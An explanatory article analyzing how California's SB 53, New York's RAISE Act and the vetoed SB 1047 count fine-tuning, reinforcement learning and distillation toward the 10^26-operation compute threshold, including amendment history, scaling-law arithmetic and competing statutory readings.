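# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Count Fine-Tuning and Distillation

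## Why later training and distillation complicate a compute threshold (2024 to early 2025)

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are 2025 state laws that regulate developers of the most powerful AI models. Both laws identify these models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. But developers seldom build a model in a single training run. They train a finished model further, or use it to train a cheaper one (distillation), so a law has to specify which operations count toward which model. SB 53 adds later training to the count. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, instead covered models distilled from a larger one. An amendment in March 2026 replaced that approach with California's wording. Both problems had already come up in 2024 over an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

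### What training compute measures

A language model is a large set of numerical parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Training on each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about six operations per parameter. Researchers therefore estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, the formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Training a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

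Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in. The justification is scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers put in more compute, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". A developer can also work out the total compute before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 operations and no known model above 10^26.

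The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into the usual stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples to give it broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on additional data, often chosen for a particular use such as mathematics or following instructions. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate the attempts as well as to adjust the weights.

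In knowledge distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains abilities similar to the teacher's with less compute than it would need to acquire them from scratch.

When a model is fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning, whether it crosses a compute threshold can depend on whether the law adds that compute to the compute used in pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26, and later trains it with another 4×10^25, for a total of 1.3×10^26. The model crosses the threshold if the law counts compute cumulatively, but not if it counts each run separately.

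Adding up a model's training runs does not address distillation. If a teacher is trained with 2×10^26 operations and a student is trained on its answers with 2×10^25, the student's total is one-fifth of the 10^26 threshold, even though its abilities depend on a training run at twice the threshold. To cover the student, a law must either take the teacher into account or set a lower threshold for students.

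### SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, placed its duties on developers of a "covered model". Until 2027, when a state agency could reset the operation counts, a model could qualify in two ways:

- training with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million;
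- fine-tuning of an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

Both costs were calculated using the average market price of cloud computing when the work began. A company that did enough fine-tuning to meet the second test became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Smaller changes to a covered model generally produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Because of a gap in the wording, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million met neither definition.

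The $10 million floor was a late addition. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill, listed the 3×10^25 figure without a minimum cost, and defended the bill as covering only models that cost over $100 million in computing power. Wiener later argued that the two floors would exempt most smaller startups, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. At 2024 prices, the $10 million floor would have had little effect. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, so 3×10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, three times the floor. The $100 million floor mattered more because it almost exactly matched the cost of 10^26 operations, so any fall in the cost of computing would have exempted models slightly above 10^26.

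The model in the example above, with 9×10^25 operations at first and 4×10^25 later, appears to have fallen outside SB 1047 altogether. Its later training was large enough and, at about $40 million, expensive enough for the second test, but that test applied only to fine-tuning "a covered model", and a model at 9×10^25 was not one. The bill also defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model or derivative. The June version had covered any trained model, but the definition narrowed over the summer. Someone might have argued that the two runs could be added together under the first test, which referred simply to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. That reading fits poorly with the bill's separate rule for fine-tuning and its definition of "developer", which was built around "initial training". Pistillo and Villalobos also tentatively conclude that fine-tuning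 would not have counted for a model that started below the threshold.

Oddly, a model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations became a new covered model after another 3×10^25 operations, while a model trained with 9×10^25 could receive the same additional training, pass 10^26 in total and remain uncovered.

The bill also handled distilled models poorly. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the derivative category could have included them, because it covered copies of a covered model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". That reading seems generous, since a student model usually has its own weights, trained on the teacher's answers, and can hardly be called a copy of the teacher. A May 2024 draft also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. An efficient student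 might have met that standard, but the legislature replaced it with fixed numbers.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more dangerous.

### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote a few months after the veto and wanted to repair compute thresholds rather than abandon them. They focused mainly on two laws then in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10^26 operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its "cumulative" training compute passes 10^25 operations, and one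 of the act's recitals lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought there was a better way to fix the American threshold than copying the word "cumulative". Counting every operation would include fine-tuning that makes a model safer or easier to use, and fine-tuning is too common for regulators to track it all. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Fine-tuning also typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

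One proposal was to count fine-tuning only when its total compute, across one or more rounds, exceeds 15% of the compute originally used to train the model. The cutoff was meant to separate ordinary adaptation from what might be retraining labelled as fine-tuning.

The 15% comes from a scaling law. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, related compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pistillo and Villalobos took the random variation in loss to be about 1%, so that a fall of about 2% would show a real improvement with 95% confidence. They then assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. If extra training multiplies compute by a factor *k*, a 2% fall requires

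k^(−0.15) = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The arithmetic is right, but the 15% cutoff is better understood as a practical choice than as the point where new abilities begin. Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes a constant amount of loss that more compute cannot remove, and the power law describes only the remainder. A 2% fall in the whole loss therefore takes considerably more than 14.4% extra compute. The law also describes training from scratch on general text, whereas fine-tuning often uses a narrow dataset to improve a narrow skill. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, one of them trained on mathematics, whose test scores changed with less than 10% additional compute. They also acknowledge a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1%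 of the pre-training compute.

Their illustration of the rule does not work as stated. They write that with a 15% cutoff, models developed with 1.5×10^25 operations would fall within the 10^26 threshold, but adding 15% to 1.5×10^25 gives only 1.7×10^25. A model has to start near 8.7×10^25 for a 15% addition to carry it over 10^26. One that starts at 1.5×10^25 needs another 8.5×10^25, almost six times its original training compute. The figure may be a slip, since 1.5×10^25 is 15% of the threshold itself. It matters because they use it to argue that enforcement would be manageable, since fewer than ten developers had models above that size.

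The 15% rule would still have closed most of SB 1047's gap. The example model's second run is 44% of its first, so it counts, and the total of 1.3×10^26 exceeds the threshold. But the rule would miss some models that start just below the threshold. A developer could take a model from 9×10^25 to 1.02×10^26 with a 13% addition, and none of that addition would count. Simple cumulative counting would include such additions, but it requires developers to track every small adjustment.

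### A lower limit for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies for distillation. A law could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. Or it could lower the threshold for students in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would bring the American limit for such models down to 10^25. The student in the earlier example, at 2×10^25 with a teacher at 2×10^26, would be covered either way.

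The remedy depends on whether the teacher model is above or below the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who distils from a teacher below the threshold and obtains the abilities of a much larger model. Only a lower threshold can cover that case. They also describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. Covering students of large teachers addresses this in principle, provided regulators can find out about unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would likewise base a student's coverage on its teacher.

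The tenfold figure is an upper estimate, and the evidence behind it is uneven. Orca, a model trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA took 50 times less compute than the Llama model it learned from. DistilBERT was only 40% smaller than its teacher, and size is not the same as training compute. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. A flat tenfold adjustment would treat many distilled models as more capable than they are. Pistillo and Villalobos still extend it to kickstarting and reincarnation, two related reinforcement learning methods that use previously trained systems to speed up the training of new ones.

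They would make similar corrections for two other techniques. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, which saves 20% to 76% of compute. Heavy use of compute when a model answers a question can also substitute for some training compute.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

The case for ignoring most fine-tuning depended on it being small compared with the original training, which is now much less true. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the full development of a group of open language models. Reinforcement learning alone took about 1.4 million processor hours, not counting training data generated in advance. That is 17% of the total and at least a fifth of the time spent on the original training. The legal measure counts operations instead of hours, and chips generating attempts usually do fewer operations per hour than chips in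 pre-training, so the share by that measure is probably lower, though still nowhere near "under 1%".

Some developers now spend most of a model's compute after the initial pre-training. Cursor, a maker of programming software, built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor vice president, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the additional training accounted for 85% of total compute, according to Cursor's *Composer* page.

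These shares show how far below 10^26 operations a base model can now start and still end up over that threshold, but not whether either model passed it. At Composer 2.5's proportions, a base model trained with 1.5×10^25 operations becomes a finished model trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos's illustration is wrong for a 15% addition but correct for an addition of this size.

Composer is a specialized product, and its proportions may not hold for general models. There is some evidence that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning depends on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed amounts of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in small test models. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. By one measure, though, larger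 models in the same experiments gained little from additional reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the resources now needed for a complete post-training process at the frontier to those needed for pre-training at the start of 2023.

Reinforcement learning also undermines the cutoff chosen by Pistillo and Villalobos, which they based on the smallest detectable fall in loss. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, although that stage is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. A measure based on loss therefore misses those gains. SB 1047's definition of fine-tuning had a related weakness. It required exposing a model to "additional data", and it is debatable whether a model's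 own scored attempts qualify.

Later training can take a growing share of compute without the total being large. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply to the post noted that the largest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

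## New York's distillation clause, March to December 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act to revive some of the ideas in California's vetoed SB 1047, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. He introduced it on 5 March 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes followed on 27 March with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), whose definitions match those in the Assembly bill.

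Bores and Gounardes left out SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models and added one for distilled models. As introduced, their bill defined a frontier model as either:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- a model produced by applying knowledge distillation to a model of that kind.

The student in the earlier example could therefore be a frontier model, although its own training fell well short of the threshold.

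The duties concerning frontier models fell only on a "large developer", a category that depended on how much a company had spent. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

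### Moving the $5 million floor

In the March text, a large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The $5 million minimum had almost no effect, because a frontier model that was not distilled cost more than $100 million by definition. The minimum could exclude only a company that had spent over $100 million entirely on distilled models costing $5 million or less each, which would take at least 21 such models.

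The clause set no minimum cost for distilled models, so a large developer that produced a capable student model for $50,000 would have owed the same duties for it as for the teacher model.

The legislature amended the bill twice, and New York labels each amended version, or print, with a letter. According to Open States, a site that tracks legislation, print A appeared in the Assembly on 16 May. It appeared in the Senate on 3 June. The New York State Senate's text of print A did not change how the $5 million floor applied. It specified "published" market prices for computing and dropped a requirement that large developers report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year. Print B followed in both houses on 9 June, and they passed it on 12 June. The New York State Senate's text of print B applied the floor to distilled models for the first time.

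| | As introduced, March | Print A, May and June | Print B, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model counts as a frontier model | At any cost | At any cost | Above $5 million |
| Large developer | One frontier model above $5 million, and over $100 million spent on frontier models in total | Same | One frontier model, and over $100 million spent on frontier models in total |
| Compute cost covers | Compute used in training | Compute used in training | Compute used in the "final training run" |
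| Duties before training for a company about to become a large developer | Yes | Yes | No |

A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause blog post on the bill, thought the move was very important. The commenter imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models, including at least one that cost $5 million. Under the older text, the fund might become a large developer if an intern then spent a few hundred dollars distilling Meta's huge Llama 4 Behemoth model.

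The fund would not have become a large developer, because the $5 million and $100 million thresholds both referred to spending on frontier models, and the fund's specialized models were not frontier models. The intern's student model might have been one, but the fund had spent only a few hundred dollars on it. Print B changed the number of models for which an existing large developer had duties.

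### What counted as knowledge distillation

The definition of knowledge distillation had gaps in nearly every part. All three versions defined it as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that come with the desired answer. Ordinary distillation fits this description because the teacher supplies the answers, but reinforcement learning fits it poorly. If the teacher only scores the student's own attempts, the student has no correct answer to copy, though it may still acquire much of the teacher's ability. Kickstarting and reincarnation, the reinforcement learning methods that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to treat like distillation, might have fallen outside the clause for this reason.

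The words "or the output" extended the clause to developers who had neither the teacher's weights nor its owner's permission. A company that bought answers from a rival's chatbot and trained on them was therefore distilling. But it might not have known whether it had made a frontier model, because that depended on how much compute the rival had used and what that compute cost, which AI companies often keep secret.

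The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, but the bill did not specify how to measure size. The number of parameters is the obvious choice, but many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so one model can have more parameters than another but use fewer per token. The clause did not cover a student as large as its teacher or larger, however size was measured. This was a large gap, because a company trying to copy a rival's abilities has no particular need to make the copy smaller.

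The clause set no benchmark for "similar or equivalent capabilities" and no margin for how far a student model could fall short of its teacher. A student trained for programming might match its teacher at writing code and be much worse at everything else. If "similar" meant close to the teacher on all tasks, the clause covered few students, because smaller models are usually worse at something. A looser reading would have covered more students, but developers would not have known how much worse a student had to be to fall outside the clause.

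The clause also did not cover a student of a student, because it applied only to distillation from a model that itself met the 10^26 and $100 million tests. Suppose a company distilled a $150 million teacher into a $20 million student, then distilled that student into a $6 million model. The $20 million model would have been a frontier model, but the $6 million model would not, because its immediate teacher qualified only through distillation. The attorney general could have argued that the two steps together counted as distilling the original teacher, but the wording gave that argument little support. A company willing to accept some loss of quality could have avoided the clause by adding an intermediate model.

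Falling computing prices could also have removed models from the law's coverage, as under SB 1047, and a second commenter on Zvi's post noticed the problem. In New York, it also affected student models. At about $100 million per 10^26 operations, the teacher in the earlier example, which used 2×10^26 operations, would cost $200 million. If prices halved, it would cost exactly $100 million, which does not exceed the limit, so the law would cover neither the teacher nor its student.

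### Fine-tuning and the "final training run"

None of the three versions specified whether fine-tuning counted towards the 10^26 operations. They covered a model "trained using" more than that number and didn't mention later training. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, and New York had no separate rule for it like the one that made cumulative counting hard to defend under SB 1047. Counting the operations from original training and fine-tuning together was therefore a reasonable reading of the RAISE Act, but not a certain one.

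Print B made this harder by limiting compute cost to the "final training run". Developers often use this phrase to distinguish the full-scale run that produces a model from the experiments before it. Excluding experiments makes the cost easier to calculate. But the bill did not define the phrase, and developers now train models in several large stages.

The model from the earlier example used 9×10^25 operations for pre-training and 4×10^25 for later training, which at the same price cost about $90 million and $40 million. If both stages belong to the final training run, the compute cost is $130 million and the model is a frontier model. If only one does, the cost is $90 million or $40 million, and the model is not covered even though it used 1.3×10^26 operations in total. The cost test could therefore exclude a model that a cumulative count of operations would include.

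Taken literally, "final" might mean only the last stage of training. A model with $150 million of pre-training and $2 million of fine-tuning would then have a compute cost of $2 million. A court would probably reject this reading because it would exempt almost every frontier model. Zvi called the definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". It was generous partly because it let developers calculate the cost using their own reasonable assessment.

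The $5 million floor for students had the same problem. A developer may pre-train a student before training it on a teacher's answers. If the pre-training costs $8 million and the distillation $3 million, the student is above the floor only if the pre-training counts. The cost of generating the teacher's answers probably did not count, since generating data is not a training run of the student.

### Who would have had duties

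Suppose a company spends $150 million training a teacher model using more than 10^26 operations, then distils it into one student for $4 million and another for $6 million. Assume both students meet the definition of distillation and these amounts are their full compute costs. All three models are frontier models under the earlier versions, but only the teacher and the $6 million student are under print B.

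Under print B, the company has spent $156 million on frontier models, which makes it a large developer. It needs a safety protocol before it deploys the $6 million student. But it would have been a large developer without either student, since the teacher alone cost more than $100 million.

If a different company trains only the $6 million student, on answers it bought from the teacher's owner, it has trained a frontier model. But its spending is $94 million short of the limit, so it has no duties. It would need to train 17 such students to become a large developer.

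The clause therefore applied mainly to smaller models made by companies that already trained very large ones. It was still useful because it covered one of the cases that worried Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a company keeps its best model private and sells only a distilled version. Under the clause, that company would have owed safety duties for the version it sold.

After the governor signed the act, John Eden, in *New York's RAISE Act*, called the clause a "trap" for startups. Eden, a lawyer at the New York firm BurgherGray, argued that a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would need a full compliance programme. His example fails under the signed text for two reasons. Spending of exactly $5 million does not exceed the floor, so the distilled model is not a frontier model. And even if the startup spent all $30 million on distilled frontier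 models, it would still be $70 million below the limit for large developers.

Eden reached that conclusion by mixing two versions of the law. The article combines the distillation clause from print B with a $500 million annual revenue test for large developers, which was a change planned for 2026. Even under that combination, the startup should be exempt because its revenue is far below $500 million. Eden treats distillation as enough on its own to trigger the law's duties, but print B placed those duties only on large developers.

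A small company had one way to become a large developer, though Eden does not mention it. If a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer became the large developer, whatever it had spent on training. A startup that bought a $6 million student model outright from a leading AI company could have acquired a large developer's duties. Ordinary licensing would not have had this effect.

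Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* is also confusing, because it lists spending "at least $5 million" on distillation among the criteria for a large developer. A reader could easily conclude that this spending was enough, although the firm's comparison with California correctly gives the test as $100 million of compute spending. The summary also includes an annual independent audit, which the legislature had removed in print B. Baker McKenzie and DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) both keep the definition of a frontier model separate from the spending test. DLA Piper adds that it was unclear whether any developer would be covered by New York's law but not by California's, which had no distillation clause.

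### Arguments for and against the clause

The sponsors promoted the bill as safety rules for the largest companies. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's protections to seatbelts and airbags and warned of AI-assisted biological attacks and automated crime. The press release stresses that the law would apply only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, but it does not explain the distillation clause.

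It also does not mention DeepSeek, the Chinese company that seems the most likely inspiration. In January 2025, two months before Bores introduced the bill, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek had also put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, just above New York's floor. The timing and the figure are suggestive but do not establish what the sponsors had in mind. If they did want to regulate companies like DeepSeek, the clause was badly suited to it, because a company whose only frontier model was a distilled one costing $5.6 million would have fallen far short of $100 million in spending.

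The better argument for the clause is Pistillo and Villalobos's general one, that a student model's own training compute understates its abilities. Industry opponents of the bill came close to making the same point. In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source AI developers and researchers, called compute "a bad proxy for actual risk" because smaller, more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. That is a good objection to a law based on compute alone, but a weaker one to a bill that also covered some smaller models because of how their developers had trained them.

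The AI Alliance objected to obligations on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models", though it did not mention distillation by name. It predicted that developers would restrict open-source releases, leaving startups without models to build on. Print B's spending test resolves much of the complaint about derived models, since a startup could distil an open model without taking on any duties. The concern about the original developers remains, because they would have had to consider how others might misuse or modify a model after its release.

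Other opponents made broader claims. Zvi reported that Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", and he replied that none of them would have to do anything. The spending test supports his reply for almost any startup, at least on distillation.

Zvi also estimated how many models the clause would reach, with help from OpenAI's o3-pro. The answer in mid-2025 was probably none, though Anthropic's Claude Haiku was a possible exception. o3-pro predicted that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more, beginning with Cohere, would be making distilled models for over $5 million. These were an AI model's guesses. A company in the second group would still have had no duties until its total spending passed $100 million.

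It is doubtful that even Haiku, the possible exception, qualified. Zvi thought xAI's Grok 3 was likely the only model then above 10^26 operations. If so, any larger Claude model used as Haiku's teacher was below the threshold, and Haiku could not have qualified however much it cost. Covering such a student would have required a lower threshold for distilled models, the other remedy Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

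Governor Kathy Hochul signed print B on 19 December 2025 with the distillation clause intact, after agreeing with the legislature to amend the act the following year. The signed act was due to take effect after 90 days, which Baker McKenzie calculated as 19 March 2026.

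## California's cumulative count, July 2025 to January 2026

While New York's bill awaited the governor's signature, Senator Scott Wiener tried again in California. His SB 53 was largely a whistleblower bill until early July 2025, when he expanded it into a transparency bill for AI developers. MultiState reported in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) that Wiener called the new text "a working draft". By September the bill also counted later training toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

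### How the clause entered the bill

The July draft regulated "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the draft had no cost test, so falling computing prices could not remove a model from coverage. On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to spare smaller startups, according to its analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

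CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes successive versions of the bill, which show that the counting clause was there by 2 September, though it may have been added earlier. The committee's July summary doesn't mention the clause, but neither does its September summary, also titled *SB 53* (2025), even though the clause was certainly in the text by then.

At first the clause was part of the definition of a large developer, which by 2 September also required annual revenue above $500 million. On 5 September, Wiener moved the clause into a new definition of "frontier model" and limited the later training it counts to modifications "the developer applies". He also created two classes of company, a "frontier developer", which can have any revenue, and a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million.

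The rewrite also removed smaller models from most of the law. Under the 2 September text, the compute test determined which companies had duties, but those duties also covered their other foundation models. A company could leave a model out of its safety protocol only by explaining why that model could not pose a material catastrophic risk. A large developer's distilled models were therefore covered by default, even though the text had no clause about distillation. After 5 September, the main duties applied only to models that themselves exceeded 10^26 operations.

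Nobody seems to have explained the counting clause in public. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen changes to the bill, and the clause is not among them. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener described the threshold as "consistent with what we did with SB 1047", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The number was consistent, but SB 1047 counted compute differently because it had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. No one at the hearing mentioned fine-tuning. Wiener and one of the bill's sponsors said that the latest amendments followed negotiations with the governor's administration, and the new wording may have come from those negotiations.

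The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The working group's advice and the yearly review

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their final report, published in June 2025, advised against relying on a single threshold. They noted that the European Union's AI Act lets regulators consider evidence besides compute, including a model's size, test results and number of users. They wanted lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

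They also warned against thresholds based on company size. A small developer can build an influential model, as in their example of DeepSeek, and a size threshold can catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used this advice against the bill in a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly. The groups complained that the bill covered only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. This was true of the 2 September text but not after 5 September, when the bill added lighter duties for smaller frontier developers.

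The July draft let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The 5 September amendments removed this power, so only the legislature can now change the definitions. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and both classes of developer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The committee expected that the department could propose criteria based on what models can do.

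The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The cumulative count does only moderately well on these criteria. A company can predict the total if it plans its later training, but not if it decides on more reinforcement learning a year later. Outsiders can estimate pre-training compute if they know a model's size and the amount of training data, but companies seldom publish enough to estimate compute for reinforcement learning.

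The department must also consider whether the definition still covers models at the frontier. McCandlish's statement that Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations is a good reason to think it does not.

### What the clause counts

The count starts with the compute for a model's original training. It then adds the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model".

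The preceding model can be below the threshold, because it only has to be a foundation model. This closes a gap in SB 1047, whose fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. The law also names reinforcement learning, which avoids the question of whether a model's own scored attempts are "additional data". The operations used to generate those attempts probably count, since the law refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning and not just to computing that adjusts the weights.

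The effect of the word "material" is less clear. The law does not define it or set a minimum like the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. "Any subsequent fine-tuning" suggests that every round counts, however small, but "other material modifications" could imply that fine-tuning must also be material to count. The difference matters only near the threshold. A model that starts at 9.95×10^25 operations passes 10^26 after 1% more training, and its developer could argue that the addition was too small to be material.

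The words "the developer applies" protect companies that release open models. If a lab publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and others fine-tune it extensively, their training does not add to the original model's count or make the lab a frontier developer.

On 5 September, Wiener inserted a second "for", so that the law counts computing for the original training run and, separately, for later modifications. Only the modifications have to come from "the developer", so when a company modifies someone else's model, the original run probably still counts toward the finished model.

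A literal reading can leave out some of the training when three or more companies work on a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, a second adds 2×10^25, and a third adds 2×10^25 more. The finished model took 1.1×10^26 operations, but the third company would count only the original run and its own work, or 9×10^25. The better reading is that all the training counts, because the law's list of what the total "shall include" does not exclude other items, and its basic test is how much compute went into training the model.

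### Who is a frontier developer

A person who makes a frontier model may not count as a frontier developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" to train it as the technical specifications for a frontier model require. This definition can be read in two ways when a company modifies someone else's model.

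On the own-compute reading, a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations. On the inherited-compute reading, the original run also counts toward the company's total, because the technical specifications include the counting clause, which adds the original run without requiring the same company to have carried it out.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes frontier developers as those who have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Taken literally, that description supports the inherited-compute reading. But it is a short summary that omits the words about the person's own compute, and it does not discuss companies that modify other companies' models.

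The own-compute reading fits the wording better. If the original run always counted, anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically have "used" enough compute, and the extra condition would add nothing. One could reply that the condition is still needed for unfinished models, because a company that has just started training has not yet used 10^26 operations and is covered only if it "intends to use" that many. That explains why the law includes "intends to use", but not why it also includes "has used".

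The timing of the amendment is better evidence. Until 5 September, the revenue test excluded small companies, however they had made their models. The new class of frontier developer had no revenue test, so it could have included every small firm that fine-tuned a very large open model. In the same amendment, Wiener added the words about the person's own compute, most likely to prevent this.

Earlier descriptions of the bill suggest the same thing. The July news article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* reported that the bill was designed not to burden startups and researchers who fine-tune models from leading developers. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors wrote that it applied to companies spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training. Both describe drafts from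 before the September rewrite, so they show the bill's general aim but not what its final wording means.

### Three cases

| Case | Compute of the finished model | Frontier developer on the own-compute reading | Frontier developer on the inherited-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab adds 3×10^25 operations to its own model of 8×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | The lab | The lab |
| A company adds 2×10^25 to another lab's open model of 9×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Nobody | The company that modified the model |
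| A small firm lightly fine-tunes another lab's model above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Only the original lab | The original lab and probably the small firm |

The lab that continues training its own model is a frontier developer on either reading, because it used all 1.1×10^26 operations itself. This holds even if the later training consists entirely of reinforcement learning. The lab must publish a transparency report when it deploys the finished model. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The earlier version of the model, at 8×10^25 operations, remains below the threshold.

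Under the own-compute reading, a company that modifies another lab's open model can create a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. The original lab used 9×10^25 operations and the modifier used 2×10^25, so neither used enough to qualify on its own. This is the best argument for the inherited-compute reading, since it seems odd for the legislature to define a model as frontier and then give nobody any duties for it. But the legislature also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the act's findings, so it may have accepted some gaps.

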